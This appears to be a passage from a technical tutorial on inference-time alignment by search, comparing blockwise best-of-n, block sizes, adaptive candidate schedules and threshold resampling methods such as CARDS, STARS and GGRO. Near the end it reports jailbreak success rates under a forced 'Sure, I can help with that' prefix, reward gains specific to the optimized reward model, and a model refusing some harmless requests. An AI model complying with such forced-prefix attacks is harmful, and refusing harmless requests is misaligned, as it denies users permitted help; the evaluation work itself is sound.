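Blockwise search can take longer than best-of-n even with the same number of samples, K. Mudgal and colleagues describe the two methods' throughput as similar at equal K, but Son and colleagues measured a large difference at K = 16 on a single A100 GPU. Best-of-n took 1.0 second per 100 tokens and blockwise search took 3.14 seconds, compared with 0.32 seconds for one unsteered response. Blockwise search stopped to score after every 16 tokens, or about six times per 100 tokens, which presumably accounts for part of the difference. Longer blocks or better software could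 reduce it.

### Streaming and changing the reward

Blockwise search takes longer than best-of-n but can feel faster because the user sees text sooner. By those timings, best-of-n takes about 2.4 seconds to produce a 240-token answer and shows nothing until the end. Blockwise search takes about 7.5 seconds but can show the first block after half a second. Mudgal and colleagues point to long texts such as essays, where waiting for K complete drafts would be intolerable.

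As with DeAL, developers can reweight rewards for each request without training. This works because V is an average, and the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. A developer with one scorer for helpfulness and another for brevity can therefore add the two scores in any proportion and get the right value function for the combined reward.

Mudgal and colleagues used this to control reply length. Selecting blocks for helpfulness and harmlessness alone, with the CD-FUDGE scorer, made replies longer. Adding a negative weight on length restored their normal length but lowered the win rate. Some of the original gain may have come from length itself, or the shorter replies may have had less room to be helpful.

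Someone still has to choose fixed weights. Son and colleagues instead recompute the weights at every block. Their search starts with equal weights, shifts them towards whichever objective the candidates serve worst, and then picks the block with the highest weighted score. Recomputing the weights added less than 4.5% to the running time of ordinary blockwise search.

To test it, they had GPT-4o compare each reply with the base model's on whichever of helpfulness and harmlessness came out worse. Adaptive weights won 59.1% of the time and equal weights 57.6%, so equal weights gave most of the benefit. Adaptive weights had a larger advantage over searches that pursued only one objective, as measured by the reward models' own scores. In a separate test with up to ten objectives, adaptive weights still beat equal ones, but the worst-served objective did less well under both as the number of objectives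 grew.

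## Choosing the block size

Two of the papers on blockwise search appear to contradict each other about block size. Mudgal and colleagues repeated their helpfulness and harmlessness experiment with different block sizes M and found that smaller blocks generally gave a worse win rate at a given KL divergence. They tested blocks of up to 32 tokens, because longer ones would lose the efficiency gains over best-of-n. Son and colleagues, by contrast, found that short blocks did much better than whole responses. On HH-RLHF, with responses of up to 256 tokens, their search over 16-token blocks at K = 4 achieved a higher reward than best-of-16, which generates four times as many tokens.

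Both results can be true because Son and colleagues compare reward per sample drawn, while Mudgal and colleagues compare quality per nat of KL divergence.

### Reward per sample and quality per nat

At K = 4, each block adds 0.64 nats to the KL bound from the previous section, so halving the block size M doubles the number of blocks and therefore the bound. The table gives the bound for a 256-token response. Every search at K = 4 generates 1,024 tokens, regardless of M.

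| Block size M | Blocks | KL bound at K = 4 | Width K that gives a bound of about 5.1 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 10.2 nats | Between 2 and 3 |
| 32 | 8 | 5.1 nats | 4 |
| 64 | 4 | 2.5 nats | 8 or 9 |
| 128 | 2 | 1.3 nats | 34 |
| 256 | 1 | 0.64 nats | 440 |

Shortening the blocks at a fixed K therefore steers the model more strongly without generating more tokens. Son and colleagues' figures bear on both this effect and whether the extra drift is worthwhile. Their "worst-case reward" is the lower of the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards.

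| Search | Tokens generated, at most | KL bound | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-token blocks, K = 2 | 512 | 2.9 nats | 0.68 |
| 16-token blocks, K = 4 | 1,024 | 9.4 nats | 0.95 |
| 256-token blocks, K = 4 | 1,024 | 1.0 nats | 0.62 |
| 256-token blocks, K = 16 | 4,096 | 3.0 nats | 0.80 |

Short blocks scored higher than whole responses with 1,024 tokens (0.95 versus 0.62), but whole responses scored higher at a bound of about 3 nats (0.80 versus 0.68). The published bounds for 256-token blocks are about 1.6 times the formula's value for a single block. Using the formula's value of 1.84 nats at K = 16 instead would make whole responses look even better per nat.

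These are upper bounds, and they are loosest for short, predictable blocks. Suppose the next block has only two possible continuations, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. Choosing the best of four samples adds 0.10 nats of true divergence if the scorer ranks the likely continuation higher, and 0.22 nats if it ranks the unlikely one higher. The bound is 0.64 nats in both cases. Part of the disadvantage that Mudgal and colleagues found for small blocks may therefore come from plotting results against the bound instead of the true divergence.

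A higher reward also doesn't guarantee a better response. When GPT-4o judged responses from Son and colleagues' equal-weight searches, the worst-case win rate was 57.0% for best-of-16 and 57.6% for 16-token blocks. Best-of-16 used the reward models directly instead of a learned value function. With 1,024 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so there is no clear difference between them, even though the short blocks have a much higher KL bound.

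### Why long blocks need more samples

Coin flips illustrate the basic reason short blocks get more reward from the same number of samples. Suppose a response consists of 50 flips and its reward is the share of heads, so an average response scores 0.5. Only about one sequence in 300 scores 0.7 or more, so best-of-n needs hundreds of sequences to reach that score reliably. With 100 flips, only about one sequence in 25,000 scores that high. A search that draws each flip twice and keeps a head whenever it gets one averages 0.75 at any sequence length.

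*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves a general version of this for responses made of m independent symbols, where the reward is the average of per-symbol scores. The rewards of long sequences cluster around their mean, so raising the reward by ε with best-of-n over whole sequences takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with m·ε².

The paper also compares block lengths at the same point on the trade-off between reward and KL divergence. It uses soft best-of-n, which draws n candidates and picks one at random with probability proportional to w = exp(r/λ). As n grows, the output distribution approaches the ideal distribution from the first section, with λ in place of β. When a block's reward is the sum of its symbols' rewards, its weight w is the product of the symbols' weights. Reweighting whole blocks and reweighting single symbols then lead to the same ideal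 distribution, and so to the same reward and KL divergence.

The number of samples needed to approximate that distribution is very different, however. The KL divergence from the ideal distribution to the output of soft best-of-n is at most

log(1 + C/n), where C = (average of w²) / (average of w)² − 1

For a block of m independent symbols, each average is a product of m equal factors. If ρ is the ratio of the two averages for one symbol, then C = ρ^m − 1, and n has to grow in proportion to ρ^m. The paper prints (ρ − 1)^m here, which can't be right because, for ρ below 2, it shrinks as blocks get longer, even at n = 1, when there is no selection. The conclusion that the number of samples needed grows exponentially still holds with the corrected formula.

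In the coin example, if heads has a weight of e and tails has a weight of 1, ρ is about 1.21. By this bound, about 107 samples of each flip are enough to bring a 50-flip sequence within 0.1 nats of the ideal distribution. Selecting among whole sequences requires about 152,000 sequences for the same guarantee. However, choosing flip by flip means the search must stop and score after every flip, which takes a lot of compute if the scorer is a large reward model.

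The paper states that language models don't meet its assumptions of independent tokens and additive rewards, which Yang and colleagues' proof also needed. An opening "Yes" makes many later sentences more likely, and one "not" can reverse the meaning of a paragraph. The theorem also assumes that each symbol's contribution to the reward is known as soon as the symbol appears. In a real search, a scorer has to estimate that contribution, and the estimate is often poor for short blocks.

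### How scorer errors change the answer

A small calculation shows what these errors do. Suppose every token makes an independent contribution to the final reward, with a standard deviation of 1 over 32 tokens. Suppose also that a noisy scorer adds an independent error, with a standard deviation of 1, to each candidate's score. If the candidates' true values have a standard deviation of s and the error has one of σ, choosing the best of K raises the reward by an average of

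e_K · s² / √(s² + σ²)

where e_K is the average of the highest of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for K = 2, 1.03 for K = 4, 1.77 for K = 16 and 2.32 for K = 60. Adding up the gains over a 256-token response gives:

| Search | Tokens generated | KL bound | Gain, exact scorer | Gain, noisy scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-token blocks, K = 2 | 512 | 3.1 nats | 6.4 | 3.7 |
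| 16-token blocks, K = 4 | 1,024 | 10.2 nats | 11.6 | 6.7 |
| Whole response, K = 16 | 4,096 | 1.8 nats | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Whole response, K = 60 | 15,360 | 3.1 nats | 6.6 | 6.2 |

With an exact scorer, short blocks and whole responses gain almost the same reward at a bound of 3.1 nats, but short blocks use a thirtieth of the tokens. With a noisy scorer, short blocks gain only 3.7 at the same bound, compared with 6.2 for whole responses. The true values of 16-token blocks have a standard deviation of 0.71, which is smaller than the scorer's error, so the error determines many of the choices, and these add drift without adding reward. For whole responses the standard deviation is 2.83, so the same error barely obscures the differences between them.

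The noisy scorer also reproduces the ranking in Son and colleagues' results, where 16-token blocks at K = 4 came first, best-of-16 second and 16-token blocks at K = 2 last. Noise would also explain Mudgal and colleagues' finding about small blocks, since their scorers picked the preferred reply in only 63% of pairs.

When the scorer is accurate, M is a convenient way to control how strongly to steer. In a test on response length, where the scorer predicted the reward well, Mudgal and colleagues fixed K at 4, 8 or 16 and changed only M to move along the trade-off curve. *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (2025) reports the same trade-off for image generators, which turn random noise into a picture over many steps. Selecting among candidate images with fewer steps between selections raised the reward, but also the divergence and the running time.

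Useful block size has a lower limit even if drift doesn't matter. On HH-RLHF, Son and colleagues found that win rates fell as blocks grew from 16 to 64 and then 256 tokens. They also tested blocks of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 128 tokens on UltraFeedback, a dataset of varied instructions, with K = 16 and five rewards. Reward improved most at 16 and 32 tokens. They suggest that the value function can't reliably predict which of several very short blocks will lead to a better response.

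Random error alone wouldn't produce that decline. In the calculation above, gains keep rising at four tokens because independent errors average out over many choices. Real scorers can make the same mistake repeatedly, such as slightly overrating a stock phrase, and shorter blocks let that mistake affect more choices.

### Giving early blocks more candidates

A search can also keep M fixed and vary K from block to block, as Quamar and colleagues did in Adaptive Blockwise Search. They divided a 128-token response into four 32-token blocks and distributed 120 candidates among them, which takes the same 3,840 tokens as best-of-30. The uniform schedule samples 30 candidates for each block. The steepest front-loaded schedule samples 64, 32, 16 and 8, and a gentler one samples 42, 34, 26 and 18.

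For mathematics, they used 64-token blocks and responses of up to 256 tokens. The scorer for this task rates reasoning at the end of each step, and a 32-token block was often too short to contain a whole step. Blocks of fixed length can end in the middle of a step, so some methods end a block where the model becomes uncertain.

The case for front-loading is that the opening often settles how a response will go. In one example, a pep talk for a teenager who feels worthless, the rewards for six candidate openings ranged from 0.92 ("I'm proud you spoke up") down to 0.05 for one that advised quitting school. A search that sampled only three might have missed the best one. Quamar and colleagues also measured the variance in rewards among candidates on 50 prompts from HH-RLHF. It fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second and by more than 75% by the fourth, so there was less to gain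 from choosing among candidates in later blocks.

That fall in variance justifies only mild front-loading. The gain from choosing the best of K candidates is roughly the standard deviation times √(2 log K), so the gain from one more candidate is roughly proportional to the standard deviation divided by K. The best split therefore makes each block's number of candidates proportional to its standard deviation. A 75% fall in variance halves the standard deviation, so the first block should get about twice as many candidates as the last. The gentle schedule is close to that ratio, while the steep one gives the first block eight times as many.

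Even so, the steep schedule did best. The table averages, across the eight models, the published win rates against the unsteered model, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Dataset | Best-of-30 | 8, 16, 32, 64 | 30 each | 42, 34, 26, 18 | 64, 32, 16, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 70.5% | 72.0% | 75.4% | 76.5% | 77.9% |
| HarmfulQA (harmful questions) | 79.1% | 82.5% | 86.3% | 87.9% | 88.1% |
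| IMDb (positive film reviews) | 80.8% | 79.5% | 84.7% | 84.8% | 87.2% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 55.1% | 56.6% | 62.8% | 62.1% | 67.9% |

One explanation is that the scorer evaluated only the text written so far. The variance of its scores therefore leaves out how an opening affects the later text, and understates how much the choice of opening matters.

Searching in blocks, even with a uniform schedule, accounts for 60% to 80% of the improvement over best-of-30 on each dataset. Steep front-loading adds another 2 to 5 points. It also lowers the KL bound slightly, from 9.7 nats to 8.7, because adding candidates to a block that already has many raises the bound very little.

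The advantage of front-loading is less certain for any single model. Each win rate comes from 300 prompts, so the standard error is about 2.5 points near 75%. The steep schedule beat the uniform one in 24 of the 32 model-dataset pairs, tied in two and lost in six. On GSM8K, two of the weaker models did best with more candidates at the end.

The GSM8K figures are also hard to interpret. Three models had win rates below 50% under the steep schedule, which would mean the search made their answers worse. Quamar and colleagues attribute the low figures to the models' limited reasoning ability, but limited ability would lower a model's accuracy, not its win rate against itself. The judge's instructions also strongly favoured longer, more detailed solutions when both answers were correct.

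In a smaller test, the schedules that worked best multiplied the number of candidates by 0.4 to 0.6 from one block to the next. Factors of 0.1 or 0.2 left too few candidates for later blocks, and factors of 0.8 or 0.9 left too few for the first. Quamar and colleagues expect other tasks to need a different schedule, such as writing a story that depends on a late twist or a program that depends on its final return statement.

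### Blocks for long reasoning

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and they work best with far longer blocks. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which averaged about 12,800 tokens per competition problem. They tested block sizes from 16 to 16,384 tokens on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Blocks of 4,096 tokens gave the highest accuracy at all three compute budgets, and accuracy fell as the blocks got shorter.

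A likely reason for this preference is that 16 tokens make almost no difference to a solution of this length. If every token contributed equally and independently to the outcome, the true values of competing 16-token blocks would vary about 4% as much as those of complete solutions, compared with nearly 60% for 4,096-token blocks. The compute needed for scoring can't explain the preference, because the value model used well under 1% as much compute as generation.

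The value model provided useful guidance at that scale. Accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues chose the intermediate blocks at random and kept everything else the same. With a budget equivalent to 256 complete solutions, the full search averaged 45.7% on four competitions. Sampling 256 independent solutions and taking a vote weighted by the same value model gave 43.2%, and an unweighted vote gave 39.7%.

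Wang and colleagues' search also ended with a weighted vote, and they didn't see the same benefit when they returned the single highest-scoring solution instead. A vote works best when the solutions are diverse, and frequent selection can leave solutions that share much of their text. Their best block size may therefore be too long for a search that doesn't end in a vote. The test is also small, since one AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

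*Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) varied the interval between choices instead of the length of the candidates. Its search keeps several partial solutions, made up of reasoning steps that each end at a blank line. After each selection, it extends every solution it kept by g − 1 steps without branching, then generates several versions of the next step and scores them. At g = 1, it scores every step.

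Scores often barely change between steps. In one study, more than half of the changes over two steps were smaller than 1% of the scorer's range. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a 1.5-billion-parameter scorer, scoring every third step (g = 3) reached about 88% accuracy on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. Scoring every step needed about four times the compute to reach 87.5%.

Most of that reduction comes from branching less often. Suppose the search generates four versions of a step at each choice, and the scorer processes only the new step. Let one unit of compute be one billion parameters applied to one step. At g = 1, each surviving solution then takes 28 units per step for generation and 6 for scoring, or 34 in total. At g = 3, it takes 14 and 2 on average, or 16 in total. In ordinary blockwise search, longer blocks reduce only the scoring compute, because the base model still generates all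 K candidates in full.

The best interval depended on the models and the budget:

- With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had no special training in mathematics, scoring every step worked best on MATH. Chen and colleagues infer that weaker models need continuous guidance.
- With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and a larger scorer of 7 billion parameters, g = 2 worked best and g = 4 was too sparse.
- At very low budgets, scoring every step was usually the safer choice. Longer intervals became more competitive as the budget grew.
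- At high budgets, the larger scorer used every second step reached a higher accuracy than the smaller one used at every step. At low budgets, it did worse.

Evidence is mixed on whether harder problems call for smaller blocks. Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that choosing step by step worked better on harder questions, and best-of-n on easier ones. Chen and colleagues found that longer intervals tended to do better at medium and high budgets on AIME, the harder of their two benchmarks. They suggest that AIME problems benefit from wider exploration, or that step scores are less reliable there. If unreliable scores are the reason, difficulty alone is a poor guide to block size, because harder problems need more guidance but also make it less accurate.

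### A procedure for setting M

The length of the response is a better starting point than any fixed number of tokens. The best setting in Wang and colleagues' test gave about three blocks per response, and Quamar and colleagues used four. A developer can start there and adjust:

1. Divide the typical response length by four. This gives 64 tokens for a 256-token chat reply and about 3,000 for a 12,000-token solution.
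2. Run the earlier check on prefix scores at that length, at half of it and at double, using blocks that share a prefix. Rule out any length at which the agreement is no better than chance. For step-by-step reasoning, a block should also hold at least one complete step.
3. Apply the latency limit. The user sees the first text after the base model has written M tokens and the scorer has run once. At 40 tokens per second for each candidate and 0.1 seconds for scoring, a two-second limit allows blocks of up to 76 tokens. If the scorer needs longer blocks than that, the product needs either a better scorer or a longer wait.
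4. Estimate the scoring cost. A scorer that rereads the whole response each time reads (B + 1)/2 tokens for every token generated, where B is the number of blocks. For a 256-token response and a scorer a tenth the size of the base model, scoring adds about 25% to the compute at M = 64 and 85% at M = 16. A scorer that stores its work on earlier text avoids most of this.
5. Choose K to keep the KL bound acceptable. Under the 10-nat limit that Mudgal and colleagues used, a 256-token response allows K = 3 at M = 16, K = 8 at M = 32 and K = 32 at M = 64.
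6. Compare the remaining block sizes with one another and with best-of-n, using the same number of generated tokens and a judge other than the scorer. If two sizes perform equally well, the longer one needs fewer scorer calls and has a lower KL bound at the same K, while the shorter one lets the user see text sooner.

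## Resampling one segment at a time

Blockwise best-of-n draws K candidates for every block, even when the first one is good. Resampling draws a single segment, scores the response so far, and keeps the segment if the score clears a threshold. Otherwise it discards the segment and draws another. An easy request may take one draw per segment while a hard one may take ten, so most of the compute goes to places where the base model does badly.

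### From rejection sampling to a threshold

The method adapts rejection sampling, a standard way to sample from a difficult distribution by filtering draws from an easier one. The target distribution here, which best trades off reward against drift from the base model, is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). The sampler draws a response y from the base model and accepts it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. If it rejects y, it draws again. The probability of drawing and accepting y in a single attempt is π_ref(y) · exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), which is proportional to the target because r_max is the same for every response.

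In the unicorn example with β = 1, the sampler always accepts a "No" answer (reward 3) and accepts a "Yes" answer (reward 1) with probability e⁻², or 13.5%. It therefore accepts a "No" on 40% of draws and a "Yes" on 0.6 × 13.5% = 8.1%. Among accepted answers, 83% open with "No", the same as under the exponential rule, and each accepted answer takes about two draws on average.

Exact sampling quickly becomes impractical. If typical responses score 7 points below the best possible one and β is 0.7, the sampler accepts about one draw in 22,000. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the reward divided by β lies between −B and B, the only general guarantee is e^(2B) draws per step. The maximum reward is also usually unknown.

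The practical version replaces r_max with a lower threshold τ:

probability of acceptance = min(1, exp((r − τ)/β))

Every response that scores above τ is now accepted on the first attempt, so the sampler no longer distinguishes good responses from excellent ones. In effect, it samples from the target distribution with all rewards capped at τ. Li and colleagues, who built CARDS on this rule in 2024, write that it ensures rewards no lower than the threshold, but that holds only as β approaches zero, and at any other setting some text that scores below τ is also accepted.

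### What changes when the sampler works on segments

Rejection sampling can also work segment by segment. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) defines the general form, in which each step samples in proportion to the base probability times an estimated value. If the estimate is exp(V_soft/β), where V_soft is the exact soft value from the section on scores, the finished responses have the same distribution as under rejection sampling of whole responses.

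CARDS replaces the soft value with the ordinary expected reward V, and then replaces V with a reward model's score for the prefix. The first substitution can reverse which prefix is preferred. In the earlier example of lookahead from two prefixes, B had a higher V than A, but at β = 0.7 the soft value is 2.65 for A and 2 for B. The exact sampler favours A because it will later reject most of A's endings with reward 0.

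Value errors also accumulate over the response. Madhow and colleagues bound the distance between the sampled and ideal distributions by a constant times the square root of the sum of squared value errors over all steps. The constant grows exponentially with the reward range, so the bound guarantees little in practice when β is small.

### How CARDS draws and accepts a segment

CARDS ends a segment when the base model's uncertainty about the next token exceeds a threshold. It measures uncertainty by entropy, the sum of −p · log p over the vocabulary, where p is each token's probability. Li and colleagues set the threshold at 3.0 for LLaMA-7B and 2.0 for Mistral-7B, and they recommend choosing one that divides each response into 5 to 10 segments. With natural logarithms, an entropy of 3.0 corresponds to about 20 equally likely tokens, and 2.0 to about 7. If the entropy stays below the threshold,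 the segment ends at a length limit, such as 32 tokens.

The threshold rises linearly with the number of tokens t, up to a maximum length of n:

τ(t) = r₀ + t · (r\* − r₀)/n, where r₀ = (1 − α) · r(x) + α · r\*

Here r(x) is the reward model's score for the prompt alone, r\* is the target score for the finished response, and α sets how high the threshold starts. Li and colleagues used α = 0.5, which starts the threshold halfway between the prompt's score and the target, because they consider early segments more important.

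Suppose the prompt scores 2 and r\* is 8.5. The threshold starts at 5.25 and reaches 6.88 after 64 of 128 tokens. At that point, a candidate that brings the response's score to 7 always passes. With β = 0.7, one that brings it to 6.2 passes 38% of the time, and one that brings it to 4.5 passes 3%. A smaller β makes the cutoff sharper.

### What CARDS gained in speed and quality

The table gives the results for LLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF, with responses of up to 128 tokens. GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 10, and the unsteered model scored 5.26.

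| Method | Tokens generated per response | Reward-model calls | Minutes per 100 responses | GPT-4 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 | 2,560 | 20 | 235 | 5.80 |
| Resampling whole responses | 2,554 | 20 | 224 | 5.79 |
| Qiu and colleagues' tree search | 856 | 45 | 96 | 6.05 |
| CARDS | 833 | 39 | 76 | 6.28 |

CARDS took 68% less time than best-of-20, and 80% less with Mistral-7B. It still discarded about 85% of the tokens it generated with LLaMA-7B. Resampling whole responses took 19.95 draws on average, which suggests that it had a limit of 20 draws and nearly always reached it.

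In the speed comparison, CARDS and best-of-20 both took about 55 milliseconds per generated token, so the test apparently generated the 20 responses one after another. This favours CARDS, because a server that generated the responses in parallel would finish best-of-20 in far less time, while CARDS must wait for each rejection before drawing another segment.

CARDS improved Mistral-7B's responses, but the size of the gain depends on the evaluator. The score from the reward model that guided CARDS rose from 5.05 to 12.49, while the score from a second reward model, trained from LLaMA-7B, rose only from 6.05 to 6.14. GPT-4's rating of the responses rose from 7.05 to 7.65, compared with 7.45 for best-of-20. Much of the increase in reward was therefore specific to the model that CARDS was optimizing.

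Li and colleagues also tried ending segments at each full stop. With Mistral-7B, this gave a slightly higher GPT-4 score than uncertainty-based boundaries (7.80 against 7.66) but used 55% more tokens. They think uncertainty-based boundaries use fewer tokens because they produce shorter segments.

### Fixed segments and full batches

A server usually generates several responses as a batch, adding one token to each at every step. This is less efficient when segments differ in length. If four segments end after 6, 10, 14 and 32 tokens and the server scores them together, it has to run for 32 steps. Those steps could produce 128 tokens, but the segments contain only 62. Redrawing segments also leaves the responses at different lengths, so the software has to pad the shorter ones.

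Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their workaround ends all segments in a batch together when the average uncertainty passes the limit, so many segments end in the wrong place. With Mistral-7B, moving from one response at a time to batches of four lowered the reward from 12.17 to 9.74 and the GPT-4 score from 7.66 to 7.48. They suggest that the padding could be reduced with a scheduler that removes finished responses from the batch.

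Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem in *STARS* by using fixed-length segments. They keep the acceptance rule and rising threshold of CARDS but drop its uncertainty measure, which they say adds computational overhead. Every response in a batch then reaches its next scoring point at the same step, whether the model is generating a new segment for it or redrawing a rejected one. Some responses still need more attempts than others, so one difficult request can still hold up a batch.

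The STARS tests used four segments of 32 tokens and allowed up to 20 draws for each. After the 20th draw, the search accepted the candidate regardless of its score. The tests compared STARS with best-of-n at n of about 10, chosen to match its compute. That implies about 1,280 generated tokens for a 128-token response, with nine out of ten rejected. GPT-4.1 compared the responses with those of the unsteered model on 300 prompts per dataset. The table shows the published win rates averaged over six models.

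| Dataset | STARS | Best-of-n, same compute |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 68.7% | 69.0% |
| HarmfulQA | 68.6% | 68.5% |
| IMDb | 65.4% | 65.0% |

The results show no clear difference between the methods. STARS did better on some models and worse on others, and each model's win rate has a standard error of about 2.7 points. Adaptive Blockwise Search, which compares all the candidates for a block, beat best-of-n on HH-RLHF with the same segment length and scorer. But the two papers used different models and budgets, so this is only weak evidence that comparing candidates works better.

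Quamar and colleagues also report that a 7-billion-parameter model guided by STARS won more than 60% of comparisons with Llama-405B. For this kind of test, the judge is told to consider only which response is less harmful, so a refusal can beat a useful answer. The same model won 49% without search, and STARS lowered the win rate of another 7-billion-parameter model from 51% to 42%. These results provide little evidence about whether search can make a small model as capable as a large one.

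### When the base model rarely writes a good segment

Redrawing helps only if the base model sometimes writes something acceptable. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, attacks on unsteered LLaMA-7B succeeded every time, and CARDS lowered the rate only to 93%. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, published in June 2026, changes what the base model proposes. The method, GGRO, works as follows:

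1. The base model writes greedily until its entropy passes a limit, which ends the segment.
2. The reward model scores the segment, and the software computes the gradient of that score with respect to the tokens. The gradient estimates how the reward would change if a different token stood in a given position.
3. The software puts the token with the largest predicted gain at the start of the segment, and the base model rewrites the rest from there.
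4. After up to eight versions, the search keeps the one with the highest reward.

GGRO has no acceptance threshold, but it needs access to the reward model's internals. The reward model and base model must also share a vocabulary for the gradient to identify a usable token.

The same paper compares several methods using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and one reward model. In its safety test, each response to a harmful request had to begin with "Sure, I can help with that." In its chat test, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored responses from 1 to 10. The paper also uses MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions.

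| Method | Attacks that succeed | Chat score | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Minutes per 100 chat prompts | Minutes per 100 MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 54.0% | 8.03 | 44.1% | – | – |
| Resampling whole responses | 47.1% | 8.57 | 53.2% | 100 | 567 |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 8.67 | 52.5% | 201 | 1,293 |
| Beam search over blocks | 34.9% | 8.39 | 51.2% | 327 | 1,860 |
| CARDS | 35.6% | 8.41 | 50.3% | 92 | 528 |
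| GGRO | 26.2% | 8.75 | 54.0% | 252 | 367 |

The most informative comparison is between CARDS and resampling whole responses, because both used the same target reward and β and took nearly the same time. CARDS was much better at resisting attacks but worse on chat and mathematics-style reasoning. The pattern was the same with a 3-billion-parameter model. After a forced "Sure", the next few words largely decide whether the model complies, so rejecting early helps. In reasoning, the reward model has little evidence until the answer appears, so it can judge complete responses better than segments.

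GGRO's clearest advantage is also in resisting attacks. When the gradient was removed, so that GGRO chose among ordinary samples of each segment, the attack success rate rose from 26% to 38%. MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by only 1.1 points, too little to matter with 210 questions. With the smaller model and a weaker reward model, 59.4% of attacks succeeded against GGRO and 60.5% against CARDS. The larger model also refused 3.6% of harmless requests with GGRO, compared with 0.4% with best-of-64. Gradient guidance looks worthwhile against attacks when the reward model is strong, but there is less reason to use it for ordinary chat.

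### What a threshold that is too high or too low does

The search accepts nearly every first draw and returns ordinary base-model text if the threshold is too low, and it keeps redrawing if the threshold is too high. The table shows both effects for a single segment, assuming candidate scores follow a normal distribution. "Hard" means β is close to zero, and "soft" means it is 0.7 standard deviations of the score. Gains are in the same unit.

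| Threshold | Average draws, hard | Average gain, hard | Average draws, soft | Average gain, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 below the mean | 1.0 | 0.06 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| At the mean | 2.0 | 0.80 | 1.4 | 0.43 |
| 1 above | 6.3 | 1.53 | 2.6 | 0.83 |
| 2 above | 44 | 2.37 | 7.3 | 1.19 |
| 3 above | 741 | 3.28 | 27 | 1.38 |

A hard threshold at the mean gains 0.80 from two draws on average, while best-of-2 gains 0.56. Resampling does better because it stops after a good first draw and continues after two bad ones. To get this advantage, the threshold must be set using the distribution of scores. If a request is harder than expected and its scores are one standard deviation lower, a hard threshold expected to take 6 draws takes 44, while a soft threshold expected to take 2.6 draws takes 7.3. Using β to soften the threshold therefore limits the extra draws when the threshold is misjudged, but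 reduces the gain.

The search also needs a limit on draws, which the published CARDS pseudocode lacks. When the limit is reached, STARS accepts the last draw, and *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes a sampler that returns its first draw, which amounts to an ordinary base-model sample. With a soft threshold 3 standard deviations above the mean, 47% of segments would use up 20 draws and fall back on an unselected candidate. These segments would get almost no steering despite the computation spent on all 20 draws. Keeping the highest-scoring rejected candidate instead takes no extra computation and gives best-of-20 for that segment.

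Li and colleagues varied both settings with LLaMA-7B. At β = 0.7, raising r\* from 8.0 to 8.5 increased the average reward from 8.08 to 8.71, but raising it to 9.0 lowered the reward to 8.48 and took 23% more tokens. At r\* = 8.5, a β of 0.1 more than doubled the tokens and gave a reward of 7.85. A β of 2.0 also took more tokens, perhaps because accepting a poor segment leaves every later candidate below the rising threshold. Lenient acceptance alone can't explain why the reward at β = 2.0 was only 3.50, below the unsteered model's 5.80. A separate test with a completely hard threshold gave a reward of 9.01, which doesn't fit the poor result at β = 0.1. The sweep supports a middle setting but doesn't establish precise values.

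### Setting the threshold from base-model rewards

A threshold from one paper rarely suits another reward model. The GGRO comparison used r\* = 12 with one reward model and 3 with another. Li and colleagues set their threshold slightly above the score that an earlier token-level method had reached, which requires running that method first. Scoring a sample of base-model responses is a more direct way to choose a threshold.

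The right threshold also varies by prompt. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, estimate it from ten base-model responses to each prompt. They replace the reward with a fixed bonus above a threshold m and nothing below it, and prove that the best m equals the average reward of the steered output. A resampler can apply this by accepting every response above m and a fixed fraction of those below it. If the ten rewards are 1 to 10 and the fraction is e⁻², or 13.5%, then m is 7.8, well above the ten rewards' mean of 5.5.

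When Wang and colleagues tested the threshold with two token-level steering methods on Qwen3-8B, it gave average rewards of 3.40 and 3.37, compared with 3.30 and 3.18 for a threshold at the sample mean. But sampling ten 128-token responses for every live request would defeat the purpose of resampling, because it takes 1,280 tokens, more than CARDS used for its entire search. A per-prompt estimate makes sense for recurring prompts or for preparing training data, as in one of the two steering methods.

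Madhow and colleagues instead learn a threshold that depends on the current prefix, so that at most a chosen fraction δ of the base model's next proposals exceed it. In their simplest version, the threshold is the prefix's own estimated value plus a constant. They tested it on LLaDA-8B, which fills in masked text over many steps. The task was to write a three-sentence story whose sentences start with A, B and C, and the reward was the share of letters in place. With δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the learned thresholds gave a reward of 0.917 with 1.6 times the compute of an unsteered response. Exact rejection gave 0.923 with 12.6 times the compute, and best-of-2 gave 0.893. They didn't test a model that writes from left to right, but a threshold tied to the prefix would also keep one poor segment from blocking all later ones in such a model.

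A developer can apply the same idea without training a model:

1. Sample ten responses to each of about 50 typical prompts, cut them at the planned boundaries and score every prefix. The data from the earlier check on prefix scores will do.
2. At each boundary, compute how much the score changed since the previous one. Find the change that only a third of the segments exceed, and set the threshold at the current prefix's score plus that amount. A hard threshold there takes about three draws per segment.
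3. Set β to about 0.7 standard deviations of those changes, and limit each segment to 10 or 20 draws.
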